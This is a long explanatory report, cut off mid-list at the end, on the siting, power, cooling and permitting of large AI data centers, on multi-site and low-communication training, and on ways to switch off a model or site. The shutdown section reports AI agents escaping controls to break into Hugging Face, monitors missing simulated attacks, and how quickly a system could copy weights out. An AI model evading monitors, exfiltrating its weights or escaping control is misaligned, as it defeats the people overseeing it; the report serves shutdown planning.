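A site can remove its servers' heat with or without evaporating water. An evaporative cooling tower lets some of its water evaporate, which cools the rest. Dry coolers use fans to blow outside air over pipes of warm liquid, and chillers add a compressor, as in a refrigerator.

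Companies often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, which usually means that the liquid cooling the chips runs through sealed pipes that the operator fills once and rarely tops up. A site with such a loop can still evaporate a great deal of water in outdoor cooling towers. The loop saves water only if the outdoor equipment releases heat without evaporating water.

A cooling tower that removes all its heat by evaporation consumes about 1.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of heat, because evaporating one liter absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, or two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour. Operators also drain some water to stop minerals from building up. A site with 1 gigawatt of IT power, used at 70 percent, would evaporate about 25 million liters (6.7 million gallons) a day. With dry coolers and a closed loop, it would evaporate almost none.

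The cooling towers that Epoch AI studied at Google's building in Omaha have a capacity of about 210 MW. By the same calculation, they would evaporate around 7.6 million liters of water a day at full load. Actual use would be lower, because the building seldom runs at full load and loses part of its heat without evaporation in cool weather.

Saving that water takes electricity. If dry cooling adds a tenth to the electricity that the computers use, the one-gigawatt site avoids evaporating about 9 billion liters a year but uses about 610 million more kilowatt-hours. That electricity costs $51 million at Epoch AI's average price, and the $35 billion site in the earlier example loses as much money in three idle days. The extra electricity use is a more serious problem where a developer can get only a fixed number of megawatts, because power used for fans and compressors is not available for chips.

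Two of the largest sites have mostly avoided evaporative cooling. Colossus 2 uses dry coolers and air-cooled chillers, and Amazon cools New Carlisle directly with outside air. These methods let developers consider places with little water, so a shortage of water rules out fewer sites than a shortage of power does. Heat is also a minor problem. It costs $60 million in the Carnegie model, about a ninth as much as a one-year delay.

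Water can still turn residents and officials against a project. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a report in December that xAI expected to use "millions of gallons of water" a day at another warehouse it had bought in Southaven. The forecast roughly matches what a gigawatt-scale site with evaporative cooling would need. xAI had promised an $80 million plant so that its Memphis data centers could reuse treated wastewater. Construction stalled, and the company told local officials that work would resume by the first quarter of 2027, according to Baxtel's *xAI*.

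### Fiber

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a message takes at least 20 milliseconds to cover the roughly 4,000 kilometers from New York to Los Angeles, and the answer takes another 20. Chatbot users will not notice this delay, because generating a response takes over 100 times longer than sending data across continents, according to Aigazine's *OpenAI Stargate signals $300B AI data center surge*.

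Distance to users hardly matters for training, because nobody is waiting for an answer. The chips in a cluster exchange data constantly, so builders put them close together, but the cluster can be far from any city. (Connecting several campuses for one training run is a separate problem.) A remote site still needs enough fiber to bring in training data and send out finished weights, but installing fiber is normally much quicker than building a high-voltage line.

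Some kinds of inference are more sensitive to delay. People notice pauses of a few tenths of a second in a spoken conversation, and a code editor that suggests the next words has to keep up with typing. An AI agent may query a company's database hundreds of times in a row, so even a 40-millisecond round trip adds up to many seconds. It helps to run these kinds of inference near the user or near the computers that hold the user's data.

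Northern Virginia still attracts data centers despite its seven-year queue for grid connections, partly because a new building there can reach the networks and databases already in the area in about a millisecond. One of the first internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, opened in the region in the early 1990s. Cloud companies followed, and they now store their customers' data there.

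Vantage valued the location enough to build and run its own 132 MW power plant at its data center in Sterling, in the middle of the Virginia district. The plant was one of only four on-site projects Cleanview found operating, but it has less than a tenth of the capacity of the one in Southaven. The largest AI sites are elsewhere, and Epoch AI finds many new ones clustered near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the Midwest and South.

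### Tax exemptions

Most American states charge companies sales tax on equipment, but most of those states exempt data centers. Epoch AI's cost model of a typical site therefore sets sales tax to zero. Many counties also reduce their property tax for years or decades.

For a site full of expensive chips, the exemption is worth a lot. Computing equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of what a data center costs to build, according to the estimates that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Take the lower figure, the $35 billion site, and Texas's state sales tax of 6.25 percent:

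$35 billion × 0.70 × 0.0625 ≈ $1.5 billion

The owner saves the tax again whenever it replaces the chips, if the exemption is still in force. Even so, the $1.5 billion saving is less than the site would lose in three idle months. Tax incentives look more important in the Carnegie model, where losing them costs about as much as a six-month delay. The model covers twelve years and includes other state and local tax breaks, which probably explains much of the difference.

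A tax exemption can decide between two sites that would get power within a few months of each other, which are likely to be in neighboring states and perhaps on the same regional grid. It cannot make up for a wait of several years for power. Since most states already offer the exemption, it gives none of them much of an advantage. A state that withdrew it alone might lose projects to its neighbors, but if all of them withdrew it together, most American sites would probably stay where they are.

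This reasoning depends on models of what developers should prefer. A test of whether exemptions change where developers build would compare otherwise similar states before and after one of them changed its law. Texas may provide such a case, because in June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott recommended ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, according to a headline carried by The Gilmer Mirror's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026).

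Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico, shows the limits of tax incentives. Doña Ana County approved a 30-year property tax abatement for it and $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, more than the state's annual economic output. The state then blocked a gas pipeline that would have fueled the site's 2.45-gigawatt power plant. Thomas concluded from satellite images that Jupiter would probably miss its 2027 opening date.

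### Local consent

Opposition to data centers became a national political issue in 2026. Residents complain about electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water. In Southaven, residents near the turbines described to Gaffney a constant drone, like a plane that takes off and never leaves. A $7 million sound wall has done little to help. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that in Louisiana, the utility Entergy has backed away from promises that its customers would not pay for the power infrastructure that Meta's data center needs.

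Texas, the state with the most large AI sites, imposed the broadest pause. On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in ERCOT's queue and halted new connections until it was done. Developers had to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community, or risk losing access to the grid (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit covered up to 300 projects (Cobler 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

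BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300,000 per megawatt. The idle site in the earlier example loses over $500,000 per megawatt every month, but projects still in the queue generally haven't bought their chips yet.

The state soon relented on some points. In September its utility commission adopted milder connection rules than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and setting later deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). By mid-November the environmental regulator was reviewing data center permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). ERCOT had said it would finish the audit by December.

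Loudoun County, Virginia, home to the network hub described above, voted in September to pause new data center applications, according to a headline on DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, set aside Amazon's proposal because of "unanswered questions", according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). On November 3, voters across the country rejected data center projects and initiatives by large margins, according to Harress. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against officials and arrests at public meetings in some disputes.

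Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but requires an air permit, which gives opponents another way to stop or delay a project. In Vineland, New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get a permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Microsoft has agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for computing capacity there, and seven of the nine installments of that capacity depend on the gas plant. In New Mexico, the developers of Project Jupiter switched from gas turbines to fuel cells, partly because of opposition to the turbines. The fuel cells emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide and need no cooling water.

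The most important permit case concerns Colossus 2. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI for running the Southaven turbines without air permits. It estimated that 27 of the turbines could release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides each year. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

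The US Justice Department intervened in June on xAI's side, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. On October 19 the court refused the department's attempt to end the case. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government can end such lawsuits, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 30 that the turbines are not "mobile sources" exempt from permits and let the suit proceed.

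Fines alone might not have deterred xAI. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court imposed the maximum and counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation a day, xAI would owe about $260 million a month. Epoch AI put the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in August, so each idle month would cost about $600 million if xAI wrote that off over five years. An order to turn off the turbines would therefore be a much greater threat than the fines. In late October, Elon Musk announced two more data centers in Southaven.

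Some states have made local objections harder to raise. A 2025 Ohio law gives on-site power plants a 45-day approval process with no public notice or hearing. In Wyoming, some developers build in existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review. Both states have very large projects planned or under construction. Opposition may therefore push data centers to places with weaker review as often as it stops them.

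### The Gulf, Johor and Inner Mongolia

The United Arab Emirates came first in the Carnegie model, with an advantage of 3.5 percent over the United States. The advantage comes mainly from speed, because Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, while an American developer has to deal separately with utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. Cheap energy and government capital also help.

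That ranking does not account for the war between the United States and Iran. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues added a six-month delay, costlier shipping and war insurance, the Emirates fell to 1.7 percent below the United States. In a prolonged war, they fell to 7.8 percent below, in sixth place. Even the prolonged-war result may be too optimistic, because it assumes an annual insurance premium of 1 percent of a site's cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an estimate that insurers in the Gulf were charging $5 million for $100 million of coverage, or 5 percent.

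Johor benefits from being next to Singapore, which has excellent undersea cable connections and many corporate customers but little land or spare electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and developers turned to Johor. A signal from Johor reaches Singapore in well under a millisecond, so a data center in Johor can serve Singapore's customers almost as if it were in the city. The wait for a grid connection in Malaysia is under three years, less than half the longest waits in Northern Virginia. Chinese companies may add to demand, since they can rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia that they cannot legally import.

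Inner Mongolia has coal, strong winds, cheap land and cold winters that make cooling easier. The Chinese government's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, launched in 2022, also steers data centers from the crowded coast to designated inland locations, including Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has its AI site. Beijing is only about 400 kilometers away, or two milliseconds by fiber. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that China Telecom's data center park in the region covers more than 10 million square feet, and puts Chinese construction costs at around $6 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, including its chips, so the buildings would be a small part of the total cost in either country.

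Power is much less of a constraint in China. The country generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. American developers have chips they cannot yet power, but data centers in Inner Mongolia are more likely to be short of chips than of electricity.

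## How many sites a model occupies

Developers who cannot get enough power in one place can divide a model's work among several sites. Training is harder to divide than answering requests, because thousands of chips have to keep combining their results, which ties them to one campus or to a few with very fast connections. Once a model is trained, each server that loads it can answer requests without the others. Closing a data center could therefore halt a training run but might barely interrupt a model already in wide use.

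### Training in lockstep

Large training runs are normally synchronous, meaning that all the chips work on the same version of the model at every step. Groups of chips divide a large batch of text among themselves, and each group calculates how the model's weights should change to predict its share of the text better. The groups then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the average to every copy of the model. The next step can't begin until this is done, so one failed or slow chip can hold up all the others (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*).

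Suppose two campuses 1,000 km apart train a model with a trillion parameters, and each step takes 20 seconds. Both have the full model and process half of every batch. They must exchange their gradients at every step, which at two bytes per parameter come to 2 terabytes in each direction:

2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 terabits

16 terabits ÷ 20 seconds = 0.8 terabits per second

The distance adds only 5 milliseconds each way.

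The 0.8 terabits per second is a minimum, because it would be enough only if data flowed throughout the step, and the gradients aren't ready at the start. If the chips stopped computing for one second to exchange gradients, the link would have to carry 16 terabits per second. That is still modest for dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes that one pair of fibers carries 51 terabits per second, over 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would need 27 minutes for each exchange.

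So the campuses need their own fiber, but they could be on different continents. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic can carry 200 terabits per second, and the 16-terabit link would use 8 percent of that.

### Companies that link their campuses

Epoch AI considered a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect the sites in a ring. The hypothetical model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take about 5 seconds. Epoch AI wanted the exchange of data between sites to take less than a quarter of a second per step, so that a 100-day run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus.

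The fiber delay takes up only 24 milliseconds of the available time. The amount of data is a bigger problem, since each link would have to carry 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centers.

Real networks may cost more. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. That is about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate, though Microsoft's network presumably has other uses besides training.

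Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer single campuses and to link them only when they could not get enough power in one place. Each link is another thing that can fail, and a company with many sites has to deal with many permitting authorities. One argument for splitting has since weakened. When Epoch AI wrote the analysis, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, and the turbines in Southaven now exceed that. But the pressure to link sites remains. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) names Google and the network equipment makers Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on connections between regions.

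Microsoft has been the most open about doing this. It has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fiber network. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles apart. The delay over that distance is just under 6 milliseconds each way. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

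It isn't clear how literally to take "one job". Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a system that assigns different kinds of work to the linked sites, including initial training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Such a system could run a single synchronous job across both states, or run separate jobs in each and pass the results along. Closing the Atlanta site would stall a single synchronous job but might not stall separate ones.

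Google has split individual training runs among data centers for years. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, its top model of 2023, across several data centers, although Transformer notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unknown. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in buildings near each other and divided each batch among them, as in the two-campus example. It also has a group of campuses in Iowa and Nebraska within about 100 km of each other, with a delay of only half a millisecond between them. In a test over the longer distance, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

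The final stages of training are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Any site with a copy of the model can generate attempts on its own, even with weights a few steps out of date, and send back the text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which more than 800 machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights. In a run like that, most of the chips could be at sites whose closure would slow the run but not stop it.

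### Exchanging updates less often

Campuses without dedicated fiber can train together if they exchange less data. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved:

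Shared change = average of (new weights − starting weights) over all sites

The sites apply this shared change to the starting weights, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds, and begin the next round from the result. Douillard and colleagues found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the two-campus example, one exchange every 500 steps reduces the average traffic from 0.8 terabits per second to 1.6 gigabits per second, which a good commercial connection can carry. A later version sends the weights in sections, which spreads the traffic evenly over time.

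The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight harms a model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same trend held for 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. The loss may be worthwhile for a company with a few large campuses if it lets the company use power it otherwise couldn't, but it is a serious handicap for a network of thousands of small contributors.

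The original DiLoCo also made fast sites wait for slow ones at every exchange. Decoupled DiLoCo (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) removed the waiting. It divides the chips into groups that train independently, and a coordinating program merges the weights from whichever groups have sent them, without waiting for the rest. A group that drops out can catch up later from the current weights.

The paper tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so some chip fails about every 26 seconds. Divided into eight groups, the chips did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent in a conventional run that can drop failed chips and carry on. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), gives a more favorable comparison of 88 with 27 percent, but the 27 percent matches the paper's result for a conventional run that can't drop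 failed chips.

Google used the new version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The connections between them ran at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, yet training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In separate tests, models trained with the method scored 64.1 percent on average, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models. All these models are small by current standards. A trillion-parameter model is about 80 times the size of Google's, and nobody has shown publicly that the method works as well at that scale.

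### Training over the public internet

Several groups have used similar methods to train models on chips that belong to many different owners. These training runs are the main test of how far low-communication training can go without large data centers.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Chips | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | up to 112 H100s | 82% |
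| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | typically 160 B200s or fewer | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 A100s | 82% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The last column gives the share of time not lost to exchanging weights.

Covenant-72B is the largest of these that produced a usable model. At least 70 participants joined and left during the run, with up to 20 contributing at a time (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). A blockchain system paid them for useful work. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model with the others. To fit the data through ordinary connections, the software sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded each to two bits, and saved the rest for later exchanges.

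Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, a model Meta trained in its own data centers in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent and Llama 2 scored 65.6. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, but Meta had trained it on nearly twice as much text. The comparison suggests that slow connections did Covenant-72B little harm. By the same comparison, the largest model trained over the internet is about three years behind the frontier.

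The main shortage is chips. At 2.5 H100e each, 160 B200s amount to about 400 H100e, and Colossus 2, the largest known site, has more than 3,600 times as many. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, and within the range of that year's largest internet runs. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs 5-fold. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that the networks could collect enough chips to sustain that growth. The Covenant run did little to narrow the gap.

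Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it was a test of the system, not a full training run. Its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped after two days because of the cost, having trained the model on a thousandth as much text. The company divided the model among chips in five American data centers, so no participant needed enough memory to hold all of it. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. That figure appears to leave out the pauses for exchanging weights. With them included, the speed was probably only a little more than half.

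BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B, whose original developers had left, was planning a trillion-parameter training run. But size alone doesn't make a frontier model, and the network would still need far more chips to train one well.

### What closing one site does to a run

If a synchronous training run uses one campus, shutting that campus down stops the run. If the run is split between two equal campuses, closing one stalls it until the operator restarts it on the other from the last saved state, and it would then continue at about half speed. If this happened halfway through a 100-day run, the remaining 50 days of work would take about 100 days. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites could keep training. Google designed the method to handle hardware failures, but it would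 handle a closed data center in much the same way.

An operator could also replace a closed site with another. In one of Google's experiments, the number of groups rose from 4 to as many as 16 during parts of the run and then fell again. Training took 38 percent less time, and the model was no worse. The saved state of a trillion-parameter run is several times larger than the weights, but sending 10 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second would take just over two hours. Closing a site therefore ends a run only if the operator has no other suitable chips, or if the order covers those chips too.

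Smaller training runs can be done at many more sites. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that in December 2025 Fairwater Atlanta alone could complete 23 runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One such run would have occupied the whole site for little more than a day, or a tenth of it for about two weeks. An order to stop the largest run in the world may therefore involve one to a few campuses, while a ban on all GPT-4-scale training would have to cover many sites.

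Whoever gives the order also has to know which campuses are working together. The company running the job knows this, but an outsider can't tell from the buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for training at distant sites with a central coordinator, and "decentralised" for training without one. Every known frontier developer is in the first group, so a government could address its order to a single company, even if the chips were in several states.

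### One copy fits in one server

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Most leading developers do not disclose the size of their models, but Kimi K2, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, has about a trillion parameters. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have roughly 190 gigabytes of fast memory each. A server with eight of them has 1.5 terabytes, enough for a model of this size and the temporary data it needs while answering requests.

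Stargate Abilene has around 400,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about a million H100e. At eight chips per copy, the site could hold 50,000 copies of the model. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to four chips per copy and allow 100,000 copies. In practice, operators often spread a model over more chips, because one large group can serve many users more efficiently than several small ones. If each copy occupied a full rack of 72 chips, Abilene could still hold more than 5,000. Any one of those racks could keep the model available, though only to a small share of its users.

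Much smaller machines can run a copy too. NVIDIA (2026) has published instructions for running what it calls "frontier-class" models on eight DGX Sparks, desktop computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each, or just over a terabyte in total. They would be far slower than a data center server and could serve few people at once, but they need no special building or power supply.

Moving a copy is also quick. At 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes.

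### Where a deployed model runs

Providers have good reasons to keep copies of a model in many places. They need more chips than one site can offer, some customers want fast answers or must keep their data in a particular country, and a fault at one site should not interrupt the service. Cloud companies divide their networks into regions, and a region normally has several availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from each other. When one fails, software sends its requests to another, and it would do the same if a government closed the building.

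Anthropic's Claude models show how widely a leading system can spread. Customers can use them through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Some of the computing capacity that Anthropic rents at New Carlisle and the two Colossus sites may also serve users.

The cloud companies' copies are partly outside Anthropic's control. According to the documentation for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon keeps the models in separate accounts that it operates in each region, and the models' developers cannot access these accounts. Anthropic could stop its own service by itself, but it would need Amazon's help to remove Claude from Bedrock.

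At the end of 2025, New Carlisle may have held close to half of Anthropic's computing capacity, and losing that much would have forced the company to ration access or postpone other work. But the model would have remained available from other sites. If three clouds each served Claude from ten regions, for example, closing one region would leave 29, each with slightly more traffic.

Stopping a deployed model therefore means shutting it down on the developer's own servers, in every region of each cloud company that serves it, and on any copies that outsiders hold. A shutdown order would have to reach all of them at about the same time, or keep anyone from restarting the model, because one remaining copy is enough to restore the others.

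## How a data center is switched off

Four companies can stop the computers at Stargate Abilene. OpenAI can end its own jobs, Oracle can take back the chips, Crusoe can turn off the power inside the buildings, and the local utility can cut the line from the grid. Each successive option depends less on the people running the AI, but also shuts down more besides that AI. At a site like Meta Prometheus, one company may fill the first three roles.

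### Ending the job

The least disruptive method is a software command. To stop a deployed model, the developer stops sending it requests and shuts down the programs that run it. To stop a training run, the developer ends the job, normally after saving its state so that the run can resume. Either should take seconds to minutes once someone decides to do it, but someone must first notice that something is wrong.

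According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI has a monitoring system that reads the written reasoning of AI agents and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The company says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before that break-in. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases.

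Thirty minutes gives a person little time to investigate. In the same time, a system that had obtained the weights of a trillion-parameter model could send two complete copies out of the building at 10 gigabits per second.

Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A stop command is fast, but nobody will give it if the monitor misses the attack. Researchers also don't yet know whether the command would work against a system built to evade it.

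### Taking back the machines

If the developer can't or won't act, the cloud company can cut the network connection, block the developer's credentials, or stop the machines it rents out. Cutting the connection prevents a model from serving users or sending anything out, but a training run inside the site can continue. Blocking credentials prevents new jobs from starting but may not affect those already running. Of the three, only stopping the machines ends both training and service to users.

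Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells a smaller version of this, called Agent Kill Switch. A customer can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. MuleSoft says the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

A cloud company could probably stop one customer's machines within minutes, provided its own control software still worked. It knows who rents each machine but may not know what the machine is computing, so without the developer's help it might have to stop everything that customer runs. It also can't stop copies of a model in a competitor's cloud. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, run in three companies' clouds.

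The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed in 2024 designing chips that work only with a valid authorization. Withholding the authorization would stop a chip in anyone's data center. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them.

### Turning off the halls

Site staff can cut the power to the computers by hand. Every large data center has uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), whose batteries take over instantly when the incoming power fails, so the computers keep running if staff open a switch between the grid and the UPS. Staff must instead open a switch between the UPS and the racks, or turn off the UPS itself.

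How much work this takes depends on the design. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, gives typical sizes of 2 to 5 MW for a central UPS and 3 to 4 kW for the units that other operators put in the racks. A 100 MW building would therefore need 20 to 50 central units or at least 25,000 rack units. Staff could not switch off that many rack units one at a time, so they would instead cut the supply to whole halls, keep the generators from starting, and wait for the batteries to run down.

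A practiced crew could probably cut power to a building in minutes, though a campus of eight buildings would take longer. Any computing since the last saved state is lost, and a sudden loss of power can damage data or equipment. The staff also need clear instructions, because they usually work for the building's operator and would be cutting off a tenant who pays billions of dollars. But of the four stops, this one is the most certain to work at a single site. It works whatever the power source, and where the switches are manual, it doesn't depend on software that an AI system might have tampered with.

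### Cutting the grid connection

A utility can open the breaker on a site's power line in seconds, often remotely and without help from anyone at the site. But engineers design data centers to keep running when they lose grid power. UPS batteries power the computers until the backup generators, usually diesel engines, start. The generators then run for as long as they have fuel. Some sites replace the batteries with a flywheel, which keeps spinning long enough to start a diesel engine. The site then runs on the engine until someone switches it back to grid power by hand.

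On July 10, 2024, this happened on a large scale in Northern Virginia. At about 7 p.m., a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. The line's automatic controls tried three times from each end to restore it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers.

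The data centers' own equipment had switched them to backup power, and the utility's equipment had disconnected none of them. Many switched because their controls are set to move the site to backup if the voltage dips three times within a minute, and to keep it there until staff reconnect it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At about that moment, demand on the grid dropped by around 1,260 MW, and it did not return for hours.

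During an event like this, "the facility keeps computing without dropping a transaction," writes Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who designs data center power systems, in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. The Virginia event therefore suggests that if a utility disconnected a data center against its operator's wishes, the computers would keep running almost unaffected for the first few hours.

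A site with its own power plant could keep running much longer. According to Thomas, Crusoe finished ten gas turbines at Abilene in January 2026, with a total capacity of 360 MW. That is about 30 percent of the site's full demand, enough for roughly 300,000 H100e if the turbines can run without the grid. Colossus 2 had no utility power in mid-May, so a utility had nothing to cut off. Stopping its electricity would have meant stopping its turbines or their gas supply.

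A grid cut is needed only when the people at a site are unwilling or unable to turn off the computers, and in that case they probably won't stop the generators either. The cut does limit how long sites that rely on diesel can keep running, as long as nobody delivers more fuel.

### What happens to the grid

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, power plants briefly produce too much, and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause other customers and power plants to disconnect.

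The 2024 event was mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off some voltage-support equipment. But NERC warned that grid planners had prepared for sudden losses of power plants but not for sudden losses of customers, which it expected to grow.

A similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW of demand. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW disconnected after another line failure in Northern Virginia. That was almost 4 percent of demand on the grid run by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states. The initial loss of 2,970 MW raised the voltage, and the high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

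Would switching off the largest AI sites do more harm than that? Three of the five largest, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, are in the area of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of eastern North America. Assuming 20 percent for cooling and other overhead, their combined demand at full load is:

(1,037 + 676 + 636) MW × 1.2 ≈ 2,800 MW

That is less than PJM lost in July, and it would be spread over three states. The grid could probably withstand even an unannounced stop at all three sites, though the voltage near each one might rise enough to make neighboring data centers switch to their generators. Texas has its own, smaller grid, where losing Abilene's 1,200 MW of demand would change the frequency more. The margin is also shrinking as sites grow, and Fairwater Wisconsin alone should need about 2,700 MW when Microsoft completes it in 2028.

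A gradual stop avoids most of the problem. If a 1.2 GW site reduced its demand evenly over ten minutes, power plants would have to reduce their output by 120 MW a minute, and grid operators could plan for it. Stops ordered through software should be gradual too, because ending a large training job idles thousands of chips at once and causes much of the same sudden drop in demand as cutting the power. Whoever orders the stop should call the grid operator first, unless ten minutes is too long to wait. The restart needs the same care, because a sudden gigawatt increase in demand is as disruptive as a sudden drop of the same size.

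### New rules for large loads

Grid operators often had no established way to make such a call. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert sent to grid companies in May, reported that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers. It listed seven actions, three of which would help in a shutdown:

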